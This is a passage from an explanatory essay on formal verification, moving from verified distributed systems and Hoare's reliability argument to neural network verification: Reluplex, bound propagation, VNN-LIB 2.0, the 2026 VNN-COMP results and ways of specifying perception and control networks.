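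The other specification bug, in IronFleet, led to a disagreement about what the system was supposed to guarantee, which the formal specification did not settle. The server was written to carry out each request only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the safeguard, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the property they set out to prove did not include carrying out each request only once.

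McCarthy had thought it unlikely that bugs in a verifier would make it approve incorrect programs. The tool that approved every program had such a bug, though it was in a program that read the prover's messages and not in the part that reasons about proofs.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues examined 555 bug reports from one year for four unverified systems. Twelve of the reports concerned protocols, with at least one for each system. They warned against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were larger, had many more features and users, and came with existing bug reports. Even so, the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is impressive, because such protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

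The bugs found were mostly in a few hundred lines of code where verified and unverified parts meet. A set of testing tools built for those places could detect 13 of the 16. Proof had therefore made testing easier by showing where it was still needed.

### Certainty and reliability

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied what people mean when they say a computer system has been proved correct. *Proof and the computer* (MacKenzie, 1996) distinguishes formal proof, which rests on the authority of logic, from rigorous argument, which rests on the authority of mathematics. A regulator or customer who hears "proved" may not know which of the two is meant, or what it covers. MacKenzie warned that commerce and regulation tempt specialists to claim certainty, and said they must resist.

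British defence researchers designed the Viper microprocessor for uses where failure could be dangerous, and its promoters advertised a proof of correctness. Avra Cohn, who worked on that proof at Cambridge, warned in 1989 that such claims exaggerated what had been verified. A company that had bought rights to the chip sued the Ministry of Defence over the claims in 1991, but went out of business before a court could decide what counts as a proof.

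Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, cites MacKenzie's finding that software errors explained only ten or so of the several thousand deaths that investigators had reliably linked to computers. Most of the ten involved wrong doses of radiation for cancer patients. In 1969 Hoare had warned that software errors could crash aircraft and even start a world war. In the 1996 paper he wrote that the problem of software errors had turned out far less serious than people had predicted, although programmers had formally proved very little software.

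He gave much of the credit to ordinary engineering. Experienced colleagues review a design before anyone writes the code. Companies use failed tests to find faults in their methods as well as in the product. Programmers add checks for situations that should never arise. Programs that look for implausible data and reset it had lengthened the time between crashes in some systems from hours to months.

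Hoare's explanation of why debugging works is more surprising. Most people use a program in a few standard ways, so the errors on those paths appear early and programmers remove them. Many errors may remain and still do little harm. Suppose that users report a hundred new errors a year, each of which would recur only once in 5,000 years. The program then contains about half a million errors, and programmers who fixed every reported one would need a thousand years to remove a fifth of them.

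This argument assumes that users are not trying to find the rare errors, but an attacker looks for them and needs only one. Regehr took up Hoare's question in a later essay of the same name. He saw no better way to escape the cycle of attacks and repairs than full verification of security properties, though he admitted that some of those properties would be very hard to formalise.

Hoare also argued that research on proof had improved software indirectly. Programmers had stopped using unrestricted jumps, which make programs hard to reason about, and had adopted types, which declare what values a variable may take. A compiler that checks types proves a modest correctness property of every program it accepts, though most programmers never think of this check as a proof.

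### Verified software in 2026

Companies still follow the pattern seen in the seL4, Csmith and Fonseca results, using proof for selected parts of a system and testing the rest. On his website, Paulson describes formal verification as practical, with an essential role at Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Firefox browser has used verified code for some of its cryptography since 2017. Cryptographic code suits proof because its specification is mathematical, seldom changes, and is much the same for everyone, unlike the specification of a railway payroll.

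AI has revived interest in taking formal verification further. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) attributes this partly to AI agents, which produce code faster than people can understand it, and partly to better tools. It mentions Signal Shot as one of the projects that aim to verify major applications from end to end.

Bugs still arise at the boundary between proof and practice. Antithesis, which sells software testing, examined implementations of Raft, the protocol that Verdi's developers had verified. In *finding bugs in raft implementations*, it credits Raft's formal specification with preventing a great many bugs, but traces others to turning that specification into working code. Antithesis has a commercial interest in such findings, but Fonseca and colleagues had no product to sell and found much the same.

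In 1979, De Millo and colleagues mentioned one kind of program that none of these projects has tackled. Engineers were using numerical code to build aircraft and drill for oil, although nobody knew why it worked or could state the conditions under which it would work. Trained neural networks are now the most important programs of this kind.

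## Treating a neural network as a program: proofs about inputs and outputs

A trained network multiplies, adds and applies functions such as ReLU in a fixed order. Bollig points out that networks, like programs, "follow a precise sequence of instructions", so formal verification applies to them in principle. An ordinary feed-forward network is in one respect easier to verify than most programs, because it has no loops. It takes the same number of steps on every input and always finishes, so the proof doesn't need a loop invariant.

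### The verification problem

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the problem much as Hoare would have. The user supplies a network f, a precondition P on its inputs and a postcondition Q on its outputs. The property holds if, for every input x,

P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

As with ordinary programs, the verifier searches for a counterexample. The user specifies a set of permitted inputs, which satisfy P, and a set of forbidden outputs, which violate Q, and the verifier has to determine whether any permitted input produces a forbidden output.

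The oldest test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the best advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes. Because that might be too much for certified aircraft hardware, they tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

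The engineers wanted the networks never to output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The precondition for this property limits each of the five inputs to a range. The property forbids outputs in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so a fault could lie between any two tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applies.

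This specification is illocutionary in McCarthy's terms, because it concerns what the networks output and not whether the aircraft stay apart. Katz and colleagues did not combine such proofs with a model of flight, but left that to later work.

Nobody can express "this picture shows a dog" as ranges of pixel values, so researchers usually verify an image classifier's robustness instead. A classifier is robust at a picture if no small change to the pixels alters its label. The precondition is that every pixel stays within a set distance of its original value, and the forbidden outputs are those in which some other label scores highest. Researchers took up this property after finding that changes too small to see could make even very accurate networks mislabel pictures. Training examples alone cannot guarantee robustness, because it covers countless pictures in no data set.

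### Bounds on a toy network

A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, is small enough to verify by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1. A person can see that y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, but a verifier has to work from the weights.

The simplest method carries a range of possible values through the network. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is sound, because y can never leave it, but it is too wide to prove the property. It is too wide because the method treats h₁ and h₂ separately. Either can reach 1, but not both on the same input.

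Splitting the inputs into two cases completes the proof. If x₁ is at least x₂, then x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 0. So h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is 0, which means y is at most 1. If x₁ is less than x₂, the same argument works with the two units exchanged.

Carrying bounds from layer to layer is known as bound propagation. The best verifiers use straight lines as bounds instead of single numbers. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the line that joins its values at the two ends of the range. Applying this to both units of the toy network gives

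y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, so the proof needs no split. Unlike plain ranges, linear bounds capture the fact that h₁ rises when h₂ falls.

Lines can also be too loose to prove a true property. In the toy network, y is never more than x₁ + x₂, but when both inputs are 0, their sum is 0 and the upper bound on y from the lines is still 1. Splitting into two cases proves the property. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y equals x₁ − x₂, which cannot exceed x₁ + x₂ because x₂ is not negative. The other case is similar.

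Most leading verifiers combine bounds and splits in a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds on the output for the whole set of inputs. If they exclude every forbidden output, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, search for an input that produces a forbidden output. If the search finds one, the property is false.
3. Otherwise, split the problem into two cases and repeat the procedure on each.

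A split can divide the range of an input or fix the state of a ReLU unit. A unit is active if its input is positive, in which case it passes the input on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once a split fixes a unit's state, the unit's output is a linear function of its input. If splits fix every unit, the whole network becomes one linear calculation, and standard methods can settle the question exactly. The procedure is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given exact arithmetic and enough time.

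These proofs can take a long time because each split can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, so there could be 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Wang's program for propositional logic had the same problem with rules that split one line into two. In practice, most of the cases never arise. Over a limited set of inputs, the bounds often show that a unit is always active or always inactive, so it needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

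The difficulty also depends on how the network is written. A tool called Relusplitter converts a network into another that computes the same function but has more units whose state the bounds do not determine. The property still holds for the new network, but it is harder to prove.

### Why no method is always fast

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and here it can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

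The proof turns formulas of propositional logic into networks. Take the formula "(p or q) and (not-p or not-q)", and let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The part "p or q" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q),

which is 1 if at least one of p and q is 1, and 0 if both are 0. Since not-p is 1 − p, the part "not-p or not-q" becomes 1 − ReLU(p + q − 1). The network adds the two results, so its output is 2 when both parts are true. Asking whether the network can output 2 is then the same as asking whether the formula can be true. It can, with p = 1 and q = 0.

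One gap remains, because a network's inputs need not be whole numbers. Setting p and q both to 0.5 also gives 2, and in some larger formulas such halves would make the network reach its target even though no choice of true and false satisfies the formula. To rule them out, one can add a second output that sums

ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1)

over all the variables, and require it to be 0. For p between 0 and 1, this expression is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is 0 only when p is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues printed a different expression for this step, one that lets 0.5 through, but with this correction their argument works.

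A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also answer every such question in logic quickly. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and networks that people train for a purpose may be much easier to verify than networks built to encode a hard formula.

### Reluplex

Before 2017, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, typically with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. General solvers did badly on larger ones. Katz and colleagues tested several solvers on eight simple problems about ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit for each problem. Z3 solved none, and the best of the others solved three. Their program, Reluplex, solved all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds.

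Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of linear constraints. Simplex starts with values that violate some constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex treats each ReLU unit's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It splits a unit into its two linear cases only after repeated repairs have failed.

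Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, x. One unit computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum, so it resembles the toy network with x in place of x₁ − x₂. Reluplex has to determine whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every variable at 0. The output is too low, so it raises the output to 0.5. To make the sum correct, it also raises the result of the first unit to 0.5. That unit now has 0 going in and 0.5 coming out, so Reluplex changes the number going in to 0.5. That number is x, so x must also be 0.5. The other unit then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found an answer without a split.

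Harder properties took much longer to prove. One is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and timed out on the other four.

Reluplex also found violations. Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" was never supposed to have the worst score, but it sometimes did in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The specification was at fault there, but another counterexample exposed a real disagreement between a network and the original table. The developers planned to remove the disagreement by retraining the network.

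Retraining may alter every weight, and the old proofs no longer apply if it does. De Millo and colleagues raised this objection to proofs about ordinary programs, but a network verifier runs without human help, so rechecking the same properties takes only computing time.

### A query language with a fixed meaning

People who use several verifiers need a common way to write properties. Since 2021, competitors have used a language called VNN-LIB, with each network in a separate file in a format called ONNX. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, describe four faults in the original version:

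- It had no formal grammar, so developers of different verifiers accepted different variants of the language.
- A query could mention only one network, with one input array and one output array.
- The user could not state which kind of numbers to reason about.
- Nobody had defined exactly which mathematical question a query stands for.

The last fault undermines any proof that a verifier produces. If two verifiers interpret the same file differently, both can be right under their own interpretation, and the user does not know which interpretation was intended. Nobody can prove a verifier sound either, since soundness means correctly answering the question in the file. The network format had the same weakness. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the documentation for convolution, a basic operation in image networks, explained only that the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and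 computes the output".

In version 2.0, the property of the toy network looks like this, after an opening line with the version number:

```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

The last line describes the forbidden outputs, so the user has to write the opposite of what they want to prove. Roy and colleagues define the meaning of a query as the yes-or-no question of whether some input to the given networks makes every assertion true. No such input exists for the toy network, so the property holds.

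VNN-LIB was awkward to define precisely because ONNX has no formal definition and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues listed what VNN-LIB needs from any network format, such as its number types and the function that each network computes, and then defined VNN-LIB in terms of that list. They also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its parts are consistent.

A query can now refer to several networks, to the same network twice, or to values in hidden layers. Referring to a network twice lets users state that raising an input never lowers an output, since this property compares two runs. In the old version, users had to merge the two copies into one file by hand, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed.

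The word "real" in the example means that the verifier may treat the network as a calculation on real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again. Subtracting 100 million from that leaves 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a computer adds the terms, and a property that is true for real numbers can fail on a computer. Many verifiers ignore this difference. Roy and colleagues chose to allow proofs about real numbers only when the user asks for them, so that nobody mistakes such a proof for one about the running program.

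### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. The competition covered seven verifiers in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and thirteen in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

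The organisers run every verifier on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points. A wrong answer loses 150, which should discourage guessing. A verifier that runs out of time or gives no answer scores zero. The organisers rescale the points so that each group of related instances counts equally.

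The regular track had 3,373 instances. The table shows the top four verifiers and two others:

| Verifier | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Total settled | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |
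| Agate | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, also won in 2025. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound, runs on graphics processors, and adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to tighten them. SuperSimple, which one of the organisers wrote as a baseline, uses some of the same bounds without branch and bound. It found most of the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found but proved little more than a quarter as many properties. Part of the gap comes from benchmarks on which SuperSimple produced no results, but the comparison still suggests that good bounds alone leave many true properties unproved.

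Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool from Anthropic. It settled only 56 fewer instances than a verifier built on years of research, though its design draws on ideas from that research.

Neural network verification has improved greatly since Reluplex. The competition includes ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which make 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three verifiers settled all 186, including those for the property on which Reluplex had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled many instances in about two seconds. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement.

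Image classifiers were harder, even those that researchers had trained to make robustness easy to prove. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on six such classifiers with 10,000 test pictures each, allowing 1,000 seconds per picture. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems overall, and on 14 per cent of the problems for one network. Kaulen then chose 60 problems of varying difficulty for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck settled 33.

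These classifiers also show how much accuracy a network can lose in exchange for a guarantee. One sorts small colour pictures into ten classes and labels 83.5 per cent of the test pictures correctly. For 66 per cent of the test pictures, the label is correct and α,β-CROWN can prove that no change of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value alters it. When researchers trained a similar network to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, its ordinary accuracy fell to 57.2 per cent, and the share with a proof fell to 35.5 per cent. Even changes of 8 steps are small compared with the differences among the photographs that a classifier would be given in use.

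### When the verifier is wrong

Eight of the thirteen verifiers received penalties. Some penalties were for missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every penalty represents a false claim about a network. Agate's developer traced many of its penalties to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. SobolBox's developer says that its "property holds" answers are unsound because it estimates the range of outputs by sampling.

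The organisers can easily expose a wrong counterexample by running the network on it. A false report that a property holds is harder to catch, since usually nobody knows the right answer. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. If no verifier finds one, the false report earns full points.

Two benchmarks address this weakness. One consists of networks built from logical formulas, much as in the proof of NP-completeness, so their designer knows the right answers in advance. SuperSimple received all 14 of its penalties on this benchmark. The other contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these and received its only penalty on the same benchmark.

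The results on another benchmark are harder to trust. It has 200 robustness problems on small vision transformers, whose architecture is related to that of language models. A verifier called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The designers had removed instances with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may be right about all 200, but it received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and any errors here would have been hard to detect.

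Floating-point arithmetic makes it hard to decide which answers are wrong. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a tiny amount. One verifier could then prove a property while another gave a counterexample to it, and both would count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample had to satisfy the input constraints exactly, and the organisers computed its output with a fixed version of one program. If the output missed the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still got its points, but the organisers could not use the counterexample to penalise other verifiers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the program that computes the output also rounds.

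It would be safer for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean does for mathematics. For the first property of the toy network, the proof could list the two cases and the bounds in each. The checker would only have to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right. The checker could be much simpler than the verifier, and nobody would need to trust the verifier, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Vibecheck's clean record is good evidence of quality, but the competition would have missed any false proof for which no other verifier found a counterexample.

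Such proofs can be very long, because each split adds a case. Reluplex made more than 1.5 million splits on the 41 networks for which it proved the property about distant aircraft. Katz and colleagues named checkable proofs as a goal in 2017. Several groups have since worked on producing them, but VNN-COMP still doesn't require them, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term aim. A checker would also need an exact definition of the query, which VNN-LIB 2.0 now provides.

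### Network size and language models

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify:

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
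| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The image generators are large, but only five input numbers can vary, so a verifier can divide the inputs into small regions. VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of its units in a fixed state. The vision transformers have about a two-thousandth as many weights as VGG16 but were far harder for α,β-CROWN to verify, because all their inputs can vary at once and they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. This was true even though their designers had simplified them by using only two or three layers and replacing one standard operation with an easier one.

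Language models are also transformers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 20,000 times as many as VGG16 and more than 30 million times as many as these vision transformers. NeuralSAT's developers have begun to work on language models, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen, *ZonoGPT: Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models*. However, no network in the competition's regular track generated text.

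safeNLP, the benchmark closest to language, includes the task of detecting when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights classifies them. The verifiers check only the small network. For each sentence, the designers generated variations with the same meaning and drew a box around the resulting numbers. The property to verify is that every point in the box receives the right label. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 1,080 instances, finding counterexamples in 662 and proving the property in the other 418. A proof doesn't cover a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

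Verifying a text generator would also mean dealing with loops, which feed-forward networks don't have. One run of a language model's network produces only the next word or part of a word. To write an answer, the system adds that piece to the input and runs the network again, often thousands of times, so a proof about the whole answer would have to cover every run.

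## Can the property that matters be written down?

A self-driving car must slow down when a stop sign appears in front of it. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use this simple requirement to show what network verifiers cannot handle. The car's network receives only pixels, so a formal version of the requirement would need a formula that is true of exactly those grids of pixel values that show a stop sign, at any position and angle. Nobody has written such a formula. Xie and colleagues argue that if somebody could, engineers would not need machine learning, because they could program the formula as a detector.

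Some researchers conclude that people use neural networks for exactly those tasks whose rules nobody can write down, so the tasks that matter most will never have a specification. Others think learned systems can be specified like any other software, given enough work.

The property that matters can sometimes be written down. The developers of ACAS Xu already had the right advice in a table, and trained networks only to save memory. A property can also be much easier to state than to achieve. Newell, Shaw and Simon's combination lock is hard to open, but anyone can tell whether it is open. Checking whether a network has recognised a stop sign, however, is as hard as the task itself, because the checking program would also have to recognise stop signs.

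### What researchers have formalised

In 2018, Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, classified the properties that researchers had stated for networks. These are the main ones:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Robustness | A small change to the pixels does not change the label |
| Input-output relation | If the inputs lie in certain ranges, so does the output |
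| Semantic invariance | A car detector gives the same answer wherever the car is in the picture |
| Monotonicity | If a bank approves one applicant, it approves an otherwise identical one with a higher income |
| Fairness | An applicant's race does not influence the decision |
| Temporal property | A network that controls a robot never leads it into a forbidden state |
| System-level property | A car keeps a minimum distance from other objects |

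The classification also includes assumptions about which inputs are likely, measures of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network, and properties of the training algorithm.

Several of these properties, such as monotonicity, compare two runs of the network. Robustness does too if it has to hold around every possible picture, not just a given one. No useful classifier can strictly satisfy this global version. If a picture of a stop sign is gradually changed into one of a speed limit sign, the label has to switch at some point, and two almost identical pictures on either side of it get different labels. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) therefore uses versions of global robustness and fairness that take the network's confidence into account, and presents the first automated method for verifying them.

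### Robust and wrong

Many of these properties are stand-ins for what people want. Xie and colleagues write robustness at a picture x* as

d(x*, x) ≤ ε implies f(x*) = f(x),

where d is the distance between two pictures, ε is the largest permitted change, and f is the network. The correct label does not appear in the formula. A network that labels every picture "speed limit 50" is perfectly robust and will never recognise a stop sign. It is the counterpart of the sorting program that always returns an empty list. A more realistic network might mistake one faded stop sign for a speed limit, and make the same mistake on every picture close to it. A verifier would correctly report that the network is robust there.

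Researchers often add the correct label to the property. But a person has to supply that label for each picture, so the proof covers only small regions around labelled pictures. It does not cover a stop sign photographed from an angle missing from the test set.

A network that refuses every loan is both monotonic and fair by most definitions. People also disagree about which formula expresses fairness. Xie and colleagues require that two applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute get the same result. A network that ignores race satisfies this formula even if it refuses everyone from a district where nearly all residents belong to one racial group. The 2018 classification also includes demographic parity, which requires the probability of approval to be the same for every group, and such a network may well violate it. A verifier could check either formula, but people have to choose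 which one to use.

Stand-in properties are still useful for finding faults. If an invisible change to a picture of a stop sign alters its label, we can tell that at least one of the two labels is wrong without having a definition of a stop sign.

### A second network as the missing formula

Xie and colleagues propose to train a second network, g, to detect stop signs, and to use it in the specification:

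g(x) = yes implies f(x) = decelerate

Xie and colleagues call g a specification network. Both networks consist of arithmetic, so an existing verifier can analyze them together. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, needed only modest changes to do this.

The guarantee is only as good as g. If both networks miss a sign half covered in snow, the property holds even though the car doesn't stop. If g mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, the property requires the car to brake for the balloon. If g never outputs "yes", every network satisfies the property. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two networks are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also suggest that regulators could supply specification networks. Agreement with a carefully tested g would be good evidence that the car brakes for stop signs, but not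 proof.

Xie and colleagues ran their experiments on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. They shrank the traffic sign images to 16 by 16 pixels to keep verification manageable. In one test, the main networks had three hidden layers of 12 units, and the specification networks had three layers of five. The verifier proved that whenever a specification network detected its type of sign, the main network output that type too. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains this success. But the property would also hold if the specification networks never detected anything, so the result means little unless their accuracy is also known. On the digits, the verifier timed out once and found counterexamples in all other cases.

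Specification networks also made the counterexamples more useful. When Xie and colleagues searched all possible images for ones that a digit classifier labelled with low confidence, they got mostly random noise. They then added a network trained to reproduce ordinary digits, and searched only the images it could reproduce closely. The new counterexamples looked like digits. An imperfect specification network is less of a problem for counterexamples than for proofs, because a person can look at each counterexample and decide whether it matters, but can't look at the infinitely many images that a proof covers.

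### Concepts from a vision-language model

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, take the missing predicates from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. CLIP turns both pictures and text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and its training makes the vectors of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. A user can then write specifications such as

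predict(truck) implies wheels > ears.

The condition is that whenever the classifier labels a picture "truck", the concept "wheels" is stronger in it than "ears". The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the average vector of several captions that mention the concept, so nobody has to define a wheel in terms of pixels. Suppose, in two dimensions, that "wheels" has the vector (1, 0), "ears" has (0, 1) and the picture has (0.8, 0.6). The cosines are 0.8 for wheels and 0.6 for ears, so the condition holds for this picture.

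Verifying the classifier together with the whole of CLIP would be difficult, so Mangal and colleagues fit a simple map from the classifier's internal vectors to CLIP's. The verifier then has to handle only these vectors and the last part of the classifier, which turns its internal vectors into labels.

This shortcut changes what the specification means. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a cat an internal vector typical of trucks. The map takes this vector to a place where "wheels" is strong, the classifier outputs "truck", and the specification holds. The proof shows that the label fits the classifier's own encoding of the picture, not that the picture contains wheels. CLIP's encoding of the picture would be a more independent check, but CLIP can also be wrong, and using it would bring back the difficulty the map was meant to avoid.

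### Specifying the car instead of the classifier

Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to specify a task that imitates human perception. They recommend starting from the whole system, whose purpose engineers can often state precisely. For a car with automatic emergency braking, the specification is

G (car moving implies distance to any object > Δ),

where G is Pnueli's operator for "always" and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula constrains the car and not the classifier. The classifier may take a bush for a tree as long as the car does not come too close to either, and Seshia and colleagues stress that some misclassifications matter more than others.

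In McCarthy's terms this specification is perlocutionary, so a proof needs assumptions about the road, the brakes and the camera. Proving that the car brakes for a pedestrian also requires proving that the network detects pedestrians in the camera's pictures, which brings back the original problem of stating which pictures contain one. Seshia and members of the same group had worked out how to derive constraints on a network's inputs from a system-level specification. They describe these constraints as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification for the network.

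A simulator offers a way to connect scenes with pictures. It draws each picture from a description of a scene, so the description records whether the scene contains a stop sign. If R(s) is the picture of scene s, the requirement becomes

s contains a stop sign implies f(R(s)) = decelerate.

Seshia and colleagues use such a function R to define robustness to small changes in a scene. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues propose using simulators to build formal specifications for perception systems. This makes it possible to state the stop-sign requirement without a formula over pixels. But the specification covers only scenes the simulator can draw, and someone has to show that the simulator's pictures are close enough to what a real camera would record.

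In October 2026, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argued in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* for specifying and verifying the system around the network rather than the network itself. Safety requirements concern objects and their positions, so they want a car's perception networks to produce an explicit description of the scene, including how uncertain each item is. Engineers could then use formal methods on the parts of the system that work from this description. While the car is running, a monitor would hand control to a simpler, verified controller if the car were about to break a safety rule.

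Zheng and colleagues accept that the description will sometimes be wrong, and want the network to report "unknown" when it is unsure. That would limit the harm from errors that show up as uncertainty, but if the network wrongly reports an empty road with high confidence, a monitor that relies on the same description will not intervene.

### Vehicle and the embedding gap

Proofs about a whole system are easier when the network's inputs stand for physical quantities. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues return to the crosswind problem that Boyer and Moore had solved for an ordinary program, but use a neural network as the controller. The car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per unit of time, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. The network receives the current and previous sensor readings and outputs a change in the car's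 sideways velocity. The theorem to prove is that the car never leaves the road.

Daggitt and colleagues divide the proof into three parts:

1. Any controller with a certain property keeps the car on the road. They proved this in Agda by induction over time. The property is that if both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, then the output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous reading, lies between −1.25 and 1.25.
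2. Any network that satisfies a translated version of the property, in the network's own units, also satisfies the original.
3. The trained network satisfies the translated version. Marabou checks this.

The translation is needed because the network does not work in metres. The system converts each reading r, which lies between −4 and 4, into (r + 4)/8, which lies between 0 and 1. If x₀ and x₁ are the converted current and previous readings and y is the output, the property becomes:

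if x₀ and x₁ are both between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then 2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y < 5.25.

An expert on cars would not recognise this as a statement about staying on the road, and anyone who wrote it by hand could easily make a mistake. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to link the two versions. With their tool, Vehicle, the user writes the property once, in metres. Vehicle translates it into queries for Marabou, a statement for Agda, and a measure of error for training the network. Previously, users typically wrote the property separately for each tool and judged informally whether the versions agreed.

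The result is a theorem about the car, not only about the network. Katz and colleagues had left that step to later work for aircraft. However, Agda accepts Marabou's answer about the network through Vehicle without checking it. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network's file, so the proof fails if someone retrains the network. The proof also assumes that the network computes with real numbers.

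Daggitt and colleagues call their example a toy, and write that the method does not easily apply to vision or language, which lack clear criteria of correctness. Their network receives the car's position as a number. If it had to work out the position from a photograph, someone would need a formula relating pixels to metres.

### Turning a formula into a loss

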